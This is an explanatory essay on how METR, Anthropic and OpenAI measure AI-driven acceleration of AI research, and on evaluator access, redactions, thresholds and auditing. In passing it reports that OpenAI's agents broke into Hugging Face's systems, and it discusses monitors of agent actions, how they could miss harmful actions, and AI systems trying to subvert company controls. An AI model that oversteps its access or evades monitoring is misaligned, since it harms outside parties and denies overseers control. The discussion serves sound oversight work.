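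METR called none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That judgment may well be right, but readers would need those scores to check it.

### Who pays METR, and who lets it in

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In *Featured Research*, a list of its work, METR acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations and other research. A company it evaluates therefore can't cut METR's salaries, but it can refuse access for the next evaluation.

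It can also influence what METR publishes. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without its usual restrictions and its raw chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before answering). METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

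Anthropic's terms for Claude Opus 5.5 in September were similar. METR (2026) had ten business days of access, wrote a summary, let Anthropic edit it, and then approved the final text. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model nevertheless cited external testing as consistent with its own finding that the model was below the AI research threshold. Both statements can be accurate, but someone who read only the system card could easily mistake the testing for an audit.

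### What Anthropic counts as dramatic acceleration

AI companies worry about models' ability to do AI research because models that help build better models could speed up every other risk. This ability is also hard to test. By early 2026 Claude had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic could no longer use them to tell one model from the next. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers.

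In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the survey's size and to how Anthropic had worded and framed the questions. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as a fifth of the whole staff might disagree with them. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up long before AI could do all the research by itself.

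The wording of such surveys matters too. In another survey from May, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of what they produced. The two can differ because doing a task three times as fast adds little value if the task wasn't worth much.

Anthropic's later system cards apply a criterion that addresses part of METR's objection. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and did not cross the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". The September card for Opus 5.5 gave a numerical criterion, reporting that Anthropic's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI.

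This criterion measures the danger more directly than a test score does, because the danger depends on how fast models improve. But it is difficult to apply. Anthropic has to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI, which nobody can observe. It also has to wait to see whether the acceleration lasts. If progress must stay at double speed for six months to count, the company will have made as much progress as it used to make in a year by the time it crosses the threshold.

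### Leading a quarter of the work

In the same month, Anthropic published a prototype "R&D Automation Index", according to which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to grade the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), developed by the research group Epoch AI. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

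The index and the system card don't contradict each other, because the share of work that AI leads doesn't determine how fast the whole moves. Suppose that AI makes a share *f* of the work go *s* times as fast and leaves the rest as it was. The overall pace becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

With *f* at 0.26, the pace rises to only 1.35 times the old one even if the AI-led work takes no time, because people still have to do the other 74%. If AI also made another 64% of the work go 1.5 times as fast, and the last 10% stayed the same, the pace would be 1.9 times the old one. The same index value could therefore correspond to almost any pace up to about double, or more if the collaboration saves more time. The formula also assumes that time spent on tasks is the main constraint. Faster coding helps less if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

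Meeting the doubling criterion has consequences for Anthropic because the criterion is part of its policy, but the index has no consequences attached. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way to let the public see what happens inside AI companies while the world considers slowing them down. A high figure supports the call for a slower pace that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a few days earlier. It is also good advertising for Claude, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic therefore had less reason to be cautious about the 26% than about the doubling, though this doesn't make the 26% wrong.

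The same post reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that an automatic monitor examined every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. That rate could be low because the agents rarely did anything wrong or because the monitor rarely caught it. To show which, Anthropic would need to report how many harmful actions the monitor misses, which it could measure by planting some, for example.

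### An outside estimate

METR returned to the question with much better access. From mid-August to late October 2026, its researchers studied Anthropic's private data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

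Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed its higher figure to including newer models that Anthropic had not released. A company that measures only the models it has released will therefore notice an acceleration late.

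METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On the benchmark index, this means AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), somewhat short of a doubling. The ends of the confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.4. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy. She might still be right, since the calculation averages over a year in which AI's contribution was growing.

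When the threshold lies well inside the confidence interval, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. In its September card, Anthropic checked whether its measures showed that progress had doubled, but with data this noisy, they could easily miss a real doubling. In the terms of Neyman and Egon Pearson, the null hypothesis was that the model was below the threshold, and the test had little power. A company that instead had to show that progress had not doubled would have failed in October.

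The 1.9 also depends on the baseline, and METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If a fairer baseline were a fifth higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The benchmark index may also exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. But automating more kinds of research could speed up progress further, and METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop this within a year, though it was not confident about that.

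Employees gave far higher estimates. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that users of the most capable internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

Nobody knows how to convert a gain in researchers' productivity into a gain in overall progress. Anthropic had argued that doubling overall progress would take a productivity increase roughly ten times larger than the one it then observed. Redwood Research, replying in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, took this to mean about a 40-fold increase and guessed that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. If the 12-fold figure were accurate and measured the same thing, Anthropic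 would be far below the 40-fold threshold but far above Redwood's five-fold one.

### A goal and a danger

OpenAI measures much the same capability, but as a goal. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that were counted as successes for the agents.

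A company whose investors want an automated AI researcher has a reason to count assisted work when it reports progress toward that goal, and a reason to exclude it when deciding whether the same system has reached a threshold for dangerous self-improvement. Requiring the company to use the same tasks and definition of success in both cases could help detect this inconsistency.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics that don't depend on a single definition. They argue that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and say little about how companies really use AI, or about whether people can still supervise the result. Their metrics include:

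- the share of research spending that goes to computing and other capital rather than staff
- how researchers divide their time
- how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and what its systems have permission to do
- how many errors in AI-generated work get past human reviewers
- incidents in which AI systems try to subvert the company's controls

Chan and colleagues are particularly interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The doubling criterion would miss a large gap that arose without any acceleration in progress, for instance because a company's agents made more mistakes than the people they replaced.

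They advise against relying on any one metric, because each has faults that others can offset. If AI were making more of the important decisions and reviewers were also finding more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone. This is sensible advice for understanding a company, but it is harder to turn into a rule, because a company with a dozen metrics and no fixed threshold can usually find a reason to carry on.

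Some of the metrics are also commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report these confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry without revealing to rivals how any one company divides its computing power.

### Whether companies avoid their own thresholds

If companies choose thresholds in their own interest, they should prefer ones that they don't expect to cross. A threshold still has to be low enough for the public to believe in it, so a company can't set it absurdly high. But it can also change the rule later. Let *D* be the cost of the duties and *K* the trust that the company would lose by weakening them. When a model reaches the threshold, the company does better to keep its promise only if

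*K* > *D*.

If this account is right, we should expect companies to weaken rules mainly when a model is close to the threshold and when the rules require them to stop work rather than add a safeguard.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite partly fits. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. This lowered *D* rather than raising the threshold. It also weakened the most expensive duty, at a time when most tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Claude.

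But the condition about competitors also suggests a coordination problem. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff, and if its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer. The company could gain if its rivals paused too, much as a translation researcher gains from a new metric once enough others have switched. Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down fits this explanation, although a company that disliked pausing might say the same. Anthropic's response to a binding rule that its rivals were ready to accept would be better evidence.

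OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest evidence against the prediction. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named it the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In August OpenAI had said that it could not rule out the Critical level, and had paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI thus treated the model as dangerous until shown otherwise, whereas Anthropic had asked whether its data showed a doubling.

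Two circumstances weaken the case somewhat. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so few people would have believed a claim that its newest model posed no serious cyber risk. The duties also left OpenAI free to sell the product, and it began to release Astra two days after announcing the level. Labeling a model as extraordinarily good at hacking may even attract some customers. Still, OpenAI gave up sales of capabilities that security firms would have paid for, which a company that simply avoided its thresholds would not have done.

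Anthropic has also accepted thresholds that place a burden on it. It treats Opus 5.5 as able to help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applies extra safeguards, but it says the model falls short of the next level, which concerns new weapons. The prediction therefore seems wrong for thresholds that require safeguards but let a company keep selling its product. It remains plausible for thresholds that would require a company to stop selling it, and there are too few cases to test the prediction properly.

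### What the law leaves to developers

Legislators have mostly left the choice of metric to AI companies. METR's reference guide for staff at these companies covers the EU code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The Act uses this threshold to decide which models its strictest rules cover, not whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. The amount of computation is easy to verify and hard to fake, but it is a crude proxy for danger because better methods let developers build the same capabilities with less of it.

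Developers who sign the voluntary EU code define their own levels of risk. The levels have to be measurable and based on what the model can do, and each risk should have at least one level that the model has not yet reached. Including an unreached level makes sense as a way to get advance warning, but it also means that a developer can nearly always report truthfully that its model is below some threshold. Such a report tells readers little unless they know where the threshold is and who set it.

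California's law similarly requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow what they publish. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to write and publish their own safety protocols. Such laws raise *K*, because a company that breaks its published rule risks a penalty as well as damage to its reputation. They do much less to stop a company from choosing a rule that is easy to meet.

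Legislators have a fair reason not to write specific benchmarks into law. Tests of AI models become outdated quickly. If a law had named a benchmark in 2024, leading models would have mastered it by now. A legislature can't replace a benchmark every six months, but an expert body with the power to update the tests could.

### What auditors could change

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors should use private information to check developers' safety claims. They say auditors should be able to define their own metrics and criteria, instead of only confirming results on tests the company picked. Auditors should also protect those criteria against gaming and withdraw a conclusion when the facts behind it change.

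Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend that the leading companies soon move to the next level, where auditors see more private data and review the whole organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how.

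METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an evaluator's access can affect its findings. In September, after ten days with Opus 5.5, METR produced findings that Anthropic could cite as consistent with its own. After 11 weeks with internal data, METR found that Anthropic had been progressing about twice as fast as before, and that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". Newer models may explain some of the difference, but METR also reviewed a private version of the August report and other data from that time.

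As a condition of the access, Anthropic could redact anything private, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's only protection was the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its own policy.

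McCandlish's second reason is serious because publishing the recipe could increase the danger METR was trying to measure. But it justifies hiding the evidence only from competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a redacted report and giving the full one to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator with the full METR report could decide for itself whether progress had doubled.

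Auditors have interests too, because a lenient auditor will get more work if companies can choose among them. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. METR avoids the payment problem but still depends on companies' permission. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Using several organisations would make it harder for Anthropic to silence one critic, but as long as the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic decides who the evaluators are and how long they stay.
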